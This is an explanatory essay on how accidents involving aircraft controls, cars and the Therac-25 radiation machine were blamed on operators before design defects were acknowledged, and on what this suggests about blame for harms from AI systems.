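# Operator blame and hidden design defects: the historical record and what it suggests about AI harms

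## What is operator error, and how does it differ from a design defect?

Operator error is an action or omission by the person using or supervising a machine, such as a driver, pilot, nurse, plant operator or software user, that an investigation names as a cause of harm. A design defect is a hazard that is present in every unit built to a design and that a feasible alternative design would have reduced. Many accidents involve both. Cars, radiation machines, airliners, nuclear plants and infusion pumps have all had cases in which the operator was blamed first and the manufacturer or a regulator acknowledged a design fault only later. The acknowledgement delay is the time from the first known harm to the first official or manufacturer statement that the design contributed. All five technologies have also had cases in which the operator really was the cause. This history matters for artificial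 intelligence because AI systems also have users, who are easy to blame.

The distinction became a research subject during the Second World War, when the phrase "pilot error" appeared increasingly often in American accident reports. Crews of P-47 fighters and of B-17 and B-25 bombers would land safely and then retract the wheels when they meant to retract the flaps, the hinged sections of the wing that give extra lift at low speed. In 1943 Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist at the Army's Wright Field in Ohio, was asked to find out why. According to Roscoe (1997), in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*, Chapanis immediately noticed that the wheel and flap controls sat side by side and in most cases were identical toggle switches or nearly identical levers. On the C-47 transport the two controls were apart and worked differently, and copilots never made the mistake. The remedy was to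 put a small rubber-tyred wheel on the end of the wheel control and a small wedge on the end of the flap control. Crews of the modified aircraft stopped retracting their wheels on the ground.

Roscoe wrote largely from memory and letters, half a century later, and he gives no counts of mishaps before and after the change, so "never" and "stopped" are probably slight overstatements. The C-47 comparison is still good evidence because the pilots were roughly similar and the cockpits differed, although transport and bomber crews had different wartime experiences. Laboratory work also supports the mechanism. Fitts (1949), in *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, shows eleven knob shapes that people told apart by touch with almost no errors, even when they wore gloves and had only about a second to grasp the knob. He thought size and colour were much less useful, because people can tell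 fewer sizes apart than shapes, and colour helps only an operator who is looking at the control in decent light.

### The 460 "pilot errors"

Paul Fitts ran the psychology branch at Wright Field after the war. He and Richard Jones, an Air Force captain, set out to learn how much of what was called pilot error resembled confusing the wheel and flap controls. They gathered 460 errors in operating aircraft controls from interviews and written reports, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today’s Planes Safer* (2022). Half were substitution errors, in which the pilot used the wrong control, such as the flap lever instead of the landing-gear lever. Nearly a fifth were adjustment errors, in which the pilot moved a control too far, too little or too slowly, and nearly another fifth were cases of forgetting. In most of the rest, the pilot moved a control in the wrong direction,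 knocked one by accident or could not reach one.

*Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (Aero Medical Laboratory, 1947), a companion study, covered 270 errors in reading instruments. Fitts and Jones asked pilots to describe in detail an error they had made or had seen someone else make. They accepted only first-hand accounts, all of them anonymous. The anonymity presumably helped, because a pilot who expects a reprimand has little reason to report a mistake. They sorted the accounts into nine categories. Instruments with several pointers, or with a pointer and a rotating dial, produced 18% of the errors. One specific mistake, misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet, made up 13% of all the errors. Another 17% were reversals, in which a pilot might read a left bank as a right bank and make it worse by trying to correct it. Pilots mistook one instrument for another in 13% of the cases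 and forgot to look at an instrument in only about 4%.

Fitts and Jones concluded that the errors were not confined to any one class of pilot or level of experience. They also concluded that proper design should make it possible to eliminate most of the errors, but only after a great deal more research on how people read instruments.

Fitts himself classed his method, which he called the critical-incident technique, as a survey for finding problems, not a controlled experiment. The collection gives no error rates, because nobody counted the flights on which pilots pulled the right lever. Errors that killed the pilot could be included only if a witness reported them. "Half of the errors" therefore means half of the errors that pilots remembered and reported, not half of all accidents. The claim that design could remove most of them was a judgement from reading the accounts, and no one had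 yet tested it.

Carelessness does not readily explain why 36 of 270 accounts describe the same 1,000-foot mistake on the same kind of instrument. The pattern also seems to extend beyond aircraft. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) applied the same categories to errors in driving and in using computers. The control-error categories fit well, and the errors of drivers and computer users looked very similar, but the instrument-reading categories fit less well.

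### Use errors, latent conditions and interlocks

People who call an act "operator error" have already judged that it was a cause. Medical device standards use a more neutral term, "use error", for a user's action or omission that leads to a result the manufacturer did not intend or the user did not expect. The term does not imply fault. A copilot who raises the wheels when he means to raise the flaps has made a use error, whether or not investigators later find the cockpit design defective.

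The British psychologist James Reason also distinguished active failures from latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act by the person in direct contact with the machine, and its effects follow almost at once. A latent condition is a weakness in a system that stays harmless until an operator's action or another event exposes it. Twin switches are a latent condition because an aircraft can make hundreds of good landings with them. Thin staffing and a muddled maintenance manual are also latent conditions, so a latent condition need not be a design defect.

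In Reason's well-known Swiss cheese model of accidents, each defence is a slice with holes in it, and harm gets through when the holes line up. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) object in *Unsafe at any AUC* that this model treats failure as random, when risk depends on how the parts of a system fit together. The objection fits the wartime bombers rather well. Chance determined which crew pulled the wrong switch on a given day, but crews kept making the mistake because of how the controls were laid out.

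An interlock is a device that physically or logically prevents a dangerous action whatever the operator does. On an aircraft, a switch in the landing gear can sense weight on the wheels and keep them from retracting while the aircraft is on the ground. Chapanis's shaped knobs make a copilot less likely to grab the wrong lever, while an interlock leaves that error just as likely but prevents its consequence. Telling crews to be more careful can help only through their own attention.

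American product liability law recognises three kinds of defect. If a single bomber leaves the factory with its flap switch wired backwards, it has a manufacturing defect because it departs from its own design. If every bomber has two identical switches side by side, the defect is in the design. If the handbook leaves out a hazard crews needed to know about, the bomber has a warning defect. Arguments about design defects tend to focus on whether a feasible alternative design would have reduced the hazard. If no practicable design could have done so, the hazard is not a design defect, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to claim that no safer design was practicable.

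### One accident, several causes

Time's *Right Pew, Wrong Church* describes an accident that is hard to classify as either operator error or a design defect. A Pan American Constellation had landed at Shannon in Ireland and was taxiing to the terminal when the pilot called for flaps up. The copilot pulled the lever beside his seat. He had spent many hours in DC-4s, where the lever in that position worked the flaps. In the Constellation it worked the landing gear, and the aircraft dropped seven feet onto the runway.

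What happened last? The copilot pulled the wrong lever, and nobody needs to dispute it.

Any of several measures could have prevented the accident. The copilot could have looked at the levers. The airline could have trained him longer on the new type. The builders could have shaped the two levers differently, fitted an interlock, or agreed on a common layout. The last option shows why it may be hard to identify a single defect. Neither cockpit need have been confusing on its own, because the hazard lay in the difference between two aircraft that the same man was expected to fly.

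Liability depends on what training the airline's duty to its passengers required, whether the lever layout met the legal test for a defect, and whether the manufacturer could raise a misuse defence by arguing that the harm came from using the product in a way it was not meant to be used. Neither of the other answers settles these legal questions.

Problems arise when people assume that the last event before an accident settles how the accident could best have been prevented and who should pay for it. Even if the copilot pulled the wrong lever, it does not follow that a better copilot was the best available prevention, still less that the copilot or his employer should pay. When this reasoning leaves a person carrying the blame for a system he had little control over, he has become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Kroll and colleagues argue more generally that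 accidents result from a combination of contributing factors and may have no single root cause, whether a broken component or an operator's mistake.

It is tempting to ask for percentages instead, so much to the human and so much to the machine. Fitts, drawing on Chapanis, gives the arithmetic for one version of this. If the errors of the parts of a system are uncorrelated, their variances add up:

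σ² (total) = σ² (human) + σ² (machine)

Suppose the machine contributes a typical error of 10 and the human a typical error of 50. The total is the square root of 10² + 50², or about 51. Perfecting the machine's own accuracy would reduce the total by only 2%, to 50. The human therefore accounts for nearly all of the error, and spending money on the machine looks pointless.

But the 50 is the error of a human using that particular dial. Give the same person a more legible dial and the 50 may fall a good deal, with the machine's own 10 unchanged. A large human share shows where the error enters the system, and it leaves open whether the cheapest way to shrink it is a new operator, a longer course or a different dial. (Chapanis and his associates knew this, and their analysis set out to measure interaction effects between people and machines separately. Pulling one of two identical switches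 is about as pure an interaction as one could find.)

### When the operator was the part to fix

Before the war, hardly anyone who studied human performance professionally worked on the design of machines. Chapanis, Garner and colleagues (1947), in *Lectures on Men and Machines*, describe two older traditions that took the equipment as given. Time-and-motion engineers looked for the best way to operate it, and personnel psychologists looked for the best person to operate it. By their account, nobody tried to design an aeroplane from the pilot's point of view until 1934. This was tolerable while there were few aircraft, because air forces could pick pilots to suit them, but mass recruitment ended that. Fitts (1947), in *Psychological Research on Equipment Design*, adds that engineers had known that designing for the operator was desirable, but in most cases lacked the data to do it. People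 could therefore blame the operator in good faith, because selection and training were the tools they had.

In the same period, researchers studying accident-proneness saw that a few workers in a factory had many accidents while a large number had none, and inferred that some people have a lasting tendency to have accidents. That inference is weaker than it looks, because chance and working conditions also produce uneven counts. If 100 workers with equal risk had 100 accidents in a year, chance alone would leave about 37 workers with no accident, 37 with one, and 26 with two or more. Those 26 would account for about 63 of the accidents. People do differ, and real accident records can be more uneven than this, but an accident count alone doesn't distinguish a clumsy worker from one assigned to the most dangerous press in the building. The 1947 instrument study does not refute accident-proneness,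 since it has no error rates for individual pilots, but it does suggest that most of the errors would still have occurred if a few bad pilots had been removed.

The best-known figure from the period is a 1931 claim by H. W. Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, that unsafe acts by workers caused 88% of industrial accidents. He sorted accident reports from insurance claim files and plant owners' records, and assigned each accident one principal cause. Critics dispute both steps. Many of the reports came from supervisors, who had an interest in blaming the worker's conduct rather than the state of the plant, and the original files are not available, so no one can repeat the sorting. The one-cause rule affects the figure even more. A man who reaches into an unguarded press has committed an unsafe act in the presence of an unsafe condition, and a sorter who must choose between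 them will usually find the act easier to see. Heinrich himself recommended machine guards, so he did not treat the 88% as proof that only workers needed correcting. A later claim that drivers cause 94% of road crashes is open to the same misreading.

### When the system has an objective

In an AI system, the defect may be in the system's goal rather than in a physical part like a cockpit lever. A system objective is what an AI system's training has led it to pursue, and misalignment is a mismatch between that objective and what the developers or users intended. Kroll and colleagues cite a model that American health care providers used to pick out high-risk patients for extra care. Its developers wanted to find the sickest people, but they used health care costs as a stand-in for sickness. Because Black patients spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, the model systematically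 underestimated their needs without any part of it breaking down. This happened even though the developers had been worried about bias from the start. If a nurse had trusted the model's score and passed over a sick patient, the nurse would have been the last person to act, but the cause would have been what the model had learned to predict.

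## Why did car design escape blame for crash injuries until the 1960s?

According to 99% Invisible's *The Nut Behind the Wheel*, crashes became the leading cause of accidental death in the United States within 25 years of the first known fatal collision, and most people in the first half of the twentieth century blamed careless drivers. Cars of the period had steel knobs on hard dashboards, windscreens of ordinary plate glass, and rigid steering columns that could impale the driver. A Chrysler safety director compared cars to women's hats, which sometimes sacrifice function to look attractive. As long as safety meant preventing crashes, carmakers could answer criticism of their designs by truthfully saying that a hard dashboard had never caused one.

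### Enforcement, education and engineering

Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, sponsored national safety conferences in 1924 and 1926. The policy that grew out of them had the slogan "three E's", for enforcement, education and engineering. *Epilogue* (2024), the Federal Highway Administration's history of the federal role in road safety, devotes much of its text to the lawyer Ralph Nader's attack on this policy. Nader pointed out that the first two E's meant the motorist and "engineering" meant the highway, so none of the three covered the car.

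The organisations that promoted the three E's had reasons to be content with this. Four car executives founded one of them, the Automotive Safety Foundation, in 1937. Another, the President's Committee for Traffic Safety, worked from government offices, but groups financed by car and insurance companies paid most of its senior staff's salaries. The National Safety Council, which compiled the national accident statistics, published nothing that compared makes or models. Most of this comes from Nader, who was an advocate. His complaint about the statistics holds regardless of anyone's motives, because without figures by model no outsider could tell whether one car killed more people than another in similar crashes.

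Carmakers also argued openly against safer design. In October 1961 John F. Gordon, the president of General Motors (GM), told the National Safety Congress that "amateur engineers" believed cars could be virtually foolproof and crashproof. He called this idea wholly unrealistic, and said that giving up on driver training and trying to make collisions harmless instead was "a perplexing combination of defeatism and wishful thinking". GM's own safety research was mostly about roads. Kenneth Stonex, a GM research official, cleared fixed objects from within 100 feet of the pavement at the company's proving ground and wanted public roads rebuilt the same way. This was good engineering, but taxpayers would have had to pay for it.

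The industry argued that safety did not sell. It cited Ford's 1956 safety campaign, after which people in the trade liked to say that Ford had sold safety and Chevrolet had sold cars. Nader replied that the 1956 Ford had barely changed from the previous year's model, and that Ford's own figures showed buyers were attracted to the safety options.

John T. Connor, the Secretary of Commerce and a former GM director, gave another, more mundane explanation for the focus on drivers. Police reported accidents largely in terms of traffic violations, and liability law was concerned with who was at fault, so driver error appeared from the records to have caused almost every crash. People then inferred that a small group of accident-prone drivers did most of the damage. The Bureau of Public Roads, the federal highway agency, checked this in about 1965 and found that the drivers who had accidents were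 almost entirely different each year. Removing everyone with two or more accidents in one year would have had virtually no effect on the next year's total.

The usual measure of progress, deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, fell from 11.4 in 1940 to 5.2 in 1962, which also made the record look better. But annual deaths per 100,000 people fell only from 26.1 in 1940 to 24.9 in 1964, because Americans were driving nearly twice as far.

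### The second collision

Hugh DeHaven wanted to know why some people survive crashes. In 1917, while training as a pilot, he lived through a mid-air collision over Texas, and he concluded in hospital that a sharp knob on his safety belt had caused his abdominal injuries. He later dropped eggs onto padding and found that one could survive a fall of 100 feet if it landed on three inches of rubber. Then he tracked down people who had survived long falls. Nader's *Head Knocker/Hugh DeHaven and Collision Safety* describes a man who fell from a 175-foot smokestack onto loose rubble and was back at work after a day in hospital. DeHaven concluded that the body can briefly withstand about 200 times the force of gravity if the force acts across the body and not along its length.

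In a car, the first collision is between the car and whatever it hits. An occupant whom nothing holds in place keeps moving at the original speed and then hits the interior, which is the second collision. If the deceleration is steady, its size depends only on the speed v and the stopping distance d:

a = v² / 2d

Suppose an unbelted driver travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) hits a hard dashboard that gives 5 centimetres. The deceleration is 13.9² / (2 × 0.05), or about 1,930 metres per second squared, about 197 g. Now suppose a belt holds the driver to the seat while the front of the car crumples, so that the driver stops over 60 centimetres of crush and belt travel. Stopping over twelve times the distance cuts the deceleration to a twelfth, about 16 g. The driver's mistake is the same in both cases. With only the hard dashboard, the driver would have to brake to about 14 km/h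 before impact to keep the deceleration to 16 g.

DeHaven's figure, which would make 197 g just about survivable, assumed a force spread across the body. A dashboard strikes a face or a breastbone, and a steel knob concentrates the force further. Real decelerations also peak well above their average, so the formula is best used to compare designs, not to predict injuries.

In 1953 DeHaven began a year-long study with the Indiana State Police, using their photographs and reports from doctors and coroners to find out which parts of a car caused injuries. Rigid steering columns stood out as a cause. Carmakers already held patents on collapsible columns, as 99% Invisible notes, so a feasible alternative design existed. Collapsible columns became standard only in 1967, more than a decade after DeHaven published.

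### One crash in nine cells

William Haddon, a physician and epidemiologist, generalized this way of thinking. Malcolm Gladwell recounts in *Wrong Turn* that Haddon went to a traffic-safety meeting in Albany in 1958 and asked the chairman, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, what data he was using, and that Moynihan was using none. Haddon thought drivers were unreliable and hard to educate, and he preferred passive measures, which protect people whether or not they cooperate.

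Haddon later set out a matrix that divides a crash into three phases (before, during and after) and sorts the factors in each phase as human, vehicle or environmental. A 1994 crash in New Jersey, which Gladwell reconstructs, illustrates the matrix. Robert Day, aged 44, drove a Jeep past a stop sign and into the path of a minivan, which pushed the Jeep into a third car.

| Phase | Human | Vehicle | Environment |
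|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Day apparently does not see the stop sign | Gladwell reports no fault in the Jeep | Trees hide the crossing traffic, and the road appears to run straight on |
| During | Day is not wearing his seat belt | Four inches separate him from a door five or six inches thick | A third car is coming the other way |
| After | Day has massive internal injuries | Rescuers probably need cutting equipment to open the third car | Day dies in hospital two hours later |

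The top left cell is enough to explain what caused the crash, but most of the possible ways to have saved Day are in the other cells. The matrix doesn't rank the cells, however, and the one that probably mattered most also covers human factors. Gladwell thinks a seat belt was Day's best chance, because it would have moved him sideways with the Jeep and kept some space between him and the door.

The minivan's driver, Stephen Capoferri, wore a seat belt, had an airbag, and was largely unhurt. His speed changed by about 25 miles per hour, the front of the van crushed by about 21 inches, and his belt stretched by up to six more. With those numbers, the formula gives an average deceleration of very roughly 9 g.

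### Is a car meant to crash?

Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. It opened with the Chevrolet Corvair, a rear-engined GM compact that he said was prone to going out of control, then attacked the whole safety establishment. In February 1966 he told a Senate subcommittee that even drunk or inattentive drivers, and the people they hit, needed a second line of defence. He meant crashworthiness, or how well a vehicle protects its occupants in a crash, whatever caused it. He argued that engineers could provide it before anyone fully understood why people crash.

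GM hired an investigator to find information that would discredit Nader. The investigator found nothing, the story leaked, and Nader became a national hero. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act almost unanimously, and President Johnson signed it in September 1966. The Act gave the federal government power to set safety standards for all new cars. The agency that set them became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), with Haddon as its first head. Heitmann's *Automobile Safety* lists padded dashboards, dual brakes, safer door latches and impact-absorbing steering columns among its standards.

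Courts were meanwhile deciding whether a carmaker owed anything to people whose injuries came from the second collision. Roy Evans died when another car hit his 1961 Chevrolet station wagon broadside. In *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), his estate claimed that the car's X-shaped frame let the side collapse and that GM was negligent not to use one that ran around the perimeter. The Seventh Circuit, a federal court of appeals, ruled for GM. The Southern District of Indiana's *Huff v. White Motor Corp* (1976) quotes the key sentence: "The intended purpose of an automobile does not include its participation in collisions". This is about the broadest form of the misuse defence, since it covers every crash.

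The majority in *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966) thought legislators should be the ones to require safer cars, according to Judge Kiley's dissent. A court that hears one case at a time is badly placed to decide how strong every car's frame should be, and Congress was working on the problem that year. But the majority also accepted that GM could foresee broadside collisions. Taken literally, their rule would have excused even a dashboard studded with nails if the nails were in plain view.

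Two years later another federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, disagreed in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). Erling Larsen was driving a 1963 Corvair in February 1964 when it collided head-on with another car, and he alleged that the impact drove the steering shaft back into his head. GM argued that the steering assembly had not caused the accident and that the company had no duty to make a car safer in a collision. The trial judge agreed, but the appeals court reversed the decision. It reasoned that collisions are a foreseeable part of ordinary use because people buy cars to drive on roads, at speed and close to other vehicles. The court required manufacturers to take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk in a collision, but not to build an accident-proof or foolproof car.

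*Polk v. Ford Motor Company* (1976) calls this the second collision doctrine and explains that it covers the extra injury a design adds in an accident the design did not cause. A driver can therefore be wholly to blame for a crash while the manufacturer is liable for part of the harm. *Evans* had ruled this out. The two courts covered different states, so for some years an injured person's rights depended on where the case was heard. The Seventh Circuit overruled *Evans* in *Huff* in 1977.

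### The Corvair on trial again

NHTSA's *Evaluation of the 1960-1963 Corvair Handling and Stability* (1972) cleared the Corvair, Nader's most famous example, after he pressed the government to investigate its handling. Engineers ran a 1963 Corvair through emergency manoeuvres alongside a Ford Falcon, a Valiant, a Volkswagen, a Renault and a later Corvair. They fitted the cars with outriggers, props that touch the ground if a car is about to roll over. The outriggers on the Volkswagen and the Renault touched the ground in some tests, but those on the 1963 Corvair, the Falcon and the Valiant never did.

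Accident records were more limited. In one study, after adjustment for drivers' ages, 9.1% of the Corvairs in accidents had mainly rollover damage, compared with 9.2% of other light American cars. In another, which counted only rollovers without an earlier collision, the figures were 14.8% and 10.9%. NHTSA concluded that the Corvair had no abnormal potential for loss of control and handled at least as well as some of its contemporaries.

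Ate Up With Motor's *Reconsidering the 1972 NHTSA Report on the Corvair*, an article on a motoring history site, raises a reasonable objection to the tests, which is that NHTSA ran them with every car at its maximum recommended load. The early Corvair's rear wheels changed their tilt as weight pressed the body down. In 1960 Jerry Titus, a racing driver and journalist, found that the car's rear end broke away suddenly in fast corners and that putting sandbags in the back cured this. Full loading may have had the same effect in 1972. One of Nader's associates had asked for tests at full load and in other conditions, but NHTSA ran only the full-load tests. The article's argument is an inference from suspension geometry and Titus's driving, so it does not show how a Corvair with only its driver aboard would have compared with the other cars.

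NHTSA's finding concerns whether Corvairs were unusually likely to go out of control. Larsen's complaint was that his Corvair's steering shaft hit him in the head. Even if NHTSA was entirely right about the handling, Nader could still be right about the steering column.

### How much is still down to the driver?

In 2015, NHTSA estimated that vehicle safety technologies had saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. Its analysts used crash records to estimate how much each technology reduced an occupant's risk of death, then used the number of actual deaths to calculate how many more people would have died without it. Improved steering columns account for 79,989 of the lives saved, and seat belts for more than half. Nobody can observe how many people would have died, so the figures are less exact than they look. The method also assumes that people in less protective cars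 would have driven the same way.

The large share for seat belts supports Gladwell's argument that safety campaigners neglected the driver. He reports that a belt alone cuts the risk of death by 43%, a belt and an airbag together by 47%, and an airbag alone by 13%. Haddon, Nader and their allies wanted airbags to replace belts and doubted that Americans would accept laws requiring belts. In the Australian state of Victoria, such a law and a publicity campaign raised belt use from 20% to 80% in the 1970s. No American state passed a belt law until 1984. Leonard Evans, a longtime GM researcher, calculated that the United States would have had about 160,000 fewer road deaths between 1979 and 1997 if its deaths had fallen as fast as Canada's or Australia's. Gladwell does not blame the whole gap on Haddon's followers, since the countries also differed in drunk driving and much else.

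Gladwell made a broader claim in a 2015 essay, which Planetizen's *Malcolm Gladwell on Transportation Safety* quotes: "the variables that really matter have to do with the driver, not the car". *A radical look at auto safety* (Taylor, 2015) summarises the evidence. About 10,000 people a year were dying because of drunk driving or not wearing a belt, and another 3,000 because of distraction. One study found that Oregon would have had 2,302 fewer deaths between 1979 and 2005 if it had kept as many state police as it had in 1979. Gladwell estimated that those police cuts caused more deaths in an average year than several of the best-known vehicle defects combined.

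Safety Research & Strategies (2016), a vehicle-safety research firm, called his explanations "seductively reductive". The belt evidence seems strong as evidence that drivers' habits can change. The comparison with defects is weaker because it counts only cars that malfunctioned, such as those whose fuel tanks caught fire. A rigid steering column that impaled a driver was working as designed, and most of the 613,501 lives NHTSA estimates were saved come from changes to cars that had no malfunction. An unbelted death can also be attributed to both driver behavior and car design, since drivers could wear belts only if someone had installed them.

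One NHTSA statistic has probably done more than any essay to keep attention on drivers. Between 2005 and 2007, the agency's investigators examined 5,470 crashes and looked for each one's "critical reason", the immediate reason for the last critical event before impact. They assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in about 2% and to the environment in about 2%, with the rest unknown. NHTSA cautioned that a critical reason was neither the cause of a crash nor a finding of fault. Officials and self-driving car companies still repeated the figure as "94% of crashes are caused by human error".

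In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, called on the Department of Transportation to stop using the figure that way. She objected that it relieved everyone else of responsibility, including road designers and vehicle makers. The coding rule allows only one entry per crash, the same flaw as in Heinrich's one-cause rule for his 88% of factory accidents. It also leaves out injuries, so the 94% counts a driver who misses a stop sign and dies against a hard door the same as one who makes the same mistake and walks away.

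## How did the Therac-25 keep overdosing patients after the first reports?

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a Canadian government-owned company, brought to market in late 1982. Clinics in the United States and Canada installed eleven of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files. AECL mostly denied that an overdose was possible or suspected a piece of hardware, so clinics went on using the machine. It seldom blamed the operators, although the case has a reputation for that.

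The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired the electron beam at a target, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the resulting X-ray beam. The filter absorbed so much of the radiation that X-ray mode needed about 100 times the electron beam current of electron mode. A rotating turntable placed spreading magnets in the beam's path for electrons, or the target and filter for X-rays. In its third position, called field light, a mirror and a lamp let the operator line up the patient with the beam off. The great danger was firing an X-ray-strength beam with the turntable in the wrong position. The previous model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and separate protective circuits to prevent this. On the Therac-25, AECL left much of this protection to software that a single programmer had written.

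### Three injuries without an explanation

On 3 June 1985, a 61-year-old woman was receiving electron treatment near her collarbone at a clinic in Marietta, Georgia. She felt a red-hot sensation and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician said this was impossible. The clinic had no printout of the treatment because the printing feature was off, and no account survives of what the console displayed. Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam. AECL's engineers called back three days later and said it could not.

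The patient received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, according to Still's later estimate. A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a normal treatment is about 200. She lost her breast and the use of her arm. AECL told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it first heard of the accident through her lawsuit in March 1986, although Still had asked "rather odd questions". Still said AECL received official notice of the suit in November 1985.

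Seven weeks after the Marietta accident, a 40-year-old woman came to a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, for her 24th treatment. The machine stopped after five seconds, displaying "H-tilt", "no dose" and "treatment pause". The operator pressed the "P" key, for "proceed", and the same thing happened. After the fifth pause the machine locked, and a hospital technician found nothing wrong with it. The patient had felt a burning "electric tingling shock" in her hip. The hospital reported a suspected overexposure, and an AECL technician later estimated the dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. She died of her cancer that November, but the autopsy noted that, had she lived, the radiation damage would have required a hip replacement.

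AECL sent an engineer, who could not reproduce the fault. The company suspected a microswitch, one of three that signalled the turntable's position to the computer. It found that one broken connection could make the position ambiguous, so it changed the switch arrangement and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. But AECL admitted in its final report to the FDA that it could not be firm about the cause. It wrote to American clinics telling them to check the turntable by eye, but did not mention that anyone had been hurt.

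Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make the machine lock after a dose-rate fault, so that operators could not resume treatment by pressing "P". AECL instead reduced the permitted retries from five to three. An independent consultant for the Hamilton clinic, and then the regulator, also recommended a separate device to verify the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one at the time.

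In December 1985, a woman treated at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes on her hip. There is no record of what her operator saw. The staff considered whether the cause was the slotted trays that shape the beam, then chemotherapy, then her heating pad, which they X-rayed to compare its wires with the stripes. They wrote to AECL on 31 January 1986. AECL's support supervisor replied that neither a malfunction of the Therac-25 nor "any operator error" could have caused the damage. He gave two pages of technical reasons and said there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown. Its physicist later explained that the staff had ruled out the machine because of the promised 100,000-fold improvement. The machine had received its new switches three months before the injury.

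So the Yakima letter explicitly cleared the operator. It also left the hospital with no suspect at all.

### Malfunction 54

On 21 March 1986, an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler was preparing a man for electron treatment of his upper back. She typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the slip, moved the cursor up and changed it to "e". She then pressed the return key several times to accept the other settings. The console displayed "beam ready", and she turned the beam on. The machine stopped, displaying "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested, and she pressed "P" to proceed.

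The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up when the beam hit him again. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He had received perhaps 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, over about a square centimetre, and he died five months later.

Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day and could not produce a Malfunction 54. According to Leveson and Turner, one of them reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, asked about other accidents, and by his account AECL's staff told him they knew of none. They suggested that the cause was electrical. An independent engineering firm looked for an electrical problem and found nothing, and the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April.

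Four days later the same operator made the same correction for a man with skin cancer on his face. Malfunction 54 appeared again. This time the intercom worked, and she heard him moaning. He told her his face felt like "fire", and he died three weeks later.

Hager took the machine out of service, telephoned AECL, and began his own investigation with the operator, who remembered exactly which keys she had pressed. They repeated the sequence until the error message appeared, and found that it depended on how fast she edited the prescription. Hager had to practise before he could type quickly enough to produce the fault at will. An AECL engineer called the next day and said he could not reproduce it, and Hager explained that the engineer needed to type faster. AECL then produced the fault on its own machine and measured a dose of 25,000 rads.

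An engineer who checks each entry carefully would have missed this fault for ever. The operator met it because long practice had made her quick. The fault was a race condition, in which the result depends on which of several tasks finishes first. Leveson and Turner work through AECL's description of the code, which leaves some gaps, and the sequence was roughly this:

1. The operator types "x" and runs down the form. When the cursor reaches the command line at the bottom, the program marks data entry as complete.
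2. The data-entry task looks up the beam settings for X-rays and starts setting several magnets, which takes about eight seconds.
3. A delay routine is supposed to check for edits during this time. It checks only while a particular flag is set, and it clears that flag at the end of its first run. It runs more than once while the magnets are being set, so it misses any later edit.
4. The operator changes "x" to "e" and returns to the command line within the eight seconds. A separate task reads the change and moves the turntable to the electron position.
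5. The data-entry task finishes with the magnets, finds data entry marked complete, and passes control to the next stage with the X-ray settings still in place.

The screen displayed the corrected prescription. The dose reading was also wrong, because the radiation saturated the detectors, so they registered a low dose. An AECL technician later testified that Malfunction 54 meant the dose was either too high or too low.

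AECL reported the accident to the FDA on 15 April 1986. This first admission that the software was at fault came more than ten months after the Marietta injury. If AECL's changes to the Hamilton switches count as an earlier acknowledgement, the delay was closer to three months, but those changes probably addressed the wrong fault.

On the same day, AECL sent clinics a letter telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts. This was the closest AECL came to treating the operators' behaviour as the problem. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor its hazards, and made the inconvenience to operators sound more important than disabling the key. The FDA declared the machine defective on 2 May.

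### A counter that rolled over to zero

The sixth accident happened at Yakima on 17 January 1987, while AECL and the FDA were still negotiating over a permanent repair. The operator had taken two film exposures to check a patient's position and turned the turntable to field light. He then pressed "set", either on the hand control or at the console, to return it to the treatment position. The console displayed "beam ready". He turned the beam on, saw no dose displayed, and pressed "P" when the machine paused. It paused again and displayed "flatness". The patient reported a burning feeling in his chest. He should have received 86 rads in all, and probably received 8,000 to 10,000. He had terminal cancer but died in April from complications of the overdose.

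The hospital's physicist ran film tests with the turntable in the field-light position. The results resembled a film that the operator had forgotten to remove from under the patient, which made that film useful evidence. AECL spent a week checking the hardware, concluded that hardware alone was probably not responsible, and then found another software fault.

While the operator finished setting up, the program ran a test routine several hundred times, adding one to a variable on each pass. If the variable was not zero, another routine checked the turntable's position. The variable occupied one byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so adding one to 255 returned it to zero, and on that pass the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed "set" at that instant, the beam could come on with the turntable still in the field-light position.

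If the operator had pressed the button at a random moment and nothing else had needed to coincide, the chance of triggering the fault would have been 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. AECL repaired it by setting the variable to the same nonzero value on every pass. Ed Miller, an FDA official, thought the same fault had probably caused the Hamilton overdose. The causes of the Marietta accident and the earlier Yakima accident remain unknown.

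AECL's quality assurance manager reportedly said that the changes the company had planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented this one. Nobody had installed them yet. In February 1987 the FDA and the Canadian authorities had AECL recommend that clinics stop using the machine for routine treatment.

### What the older interlocks had hidden

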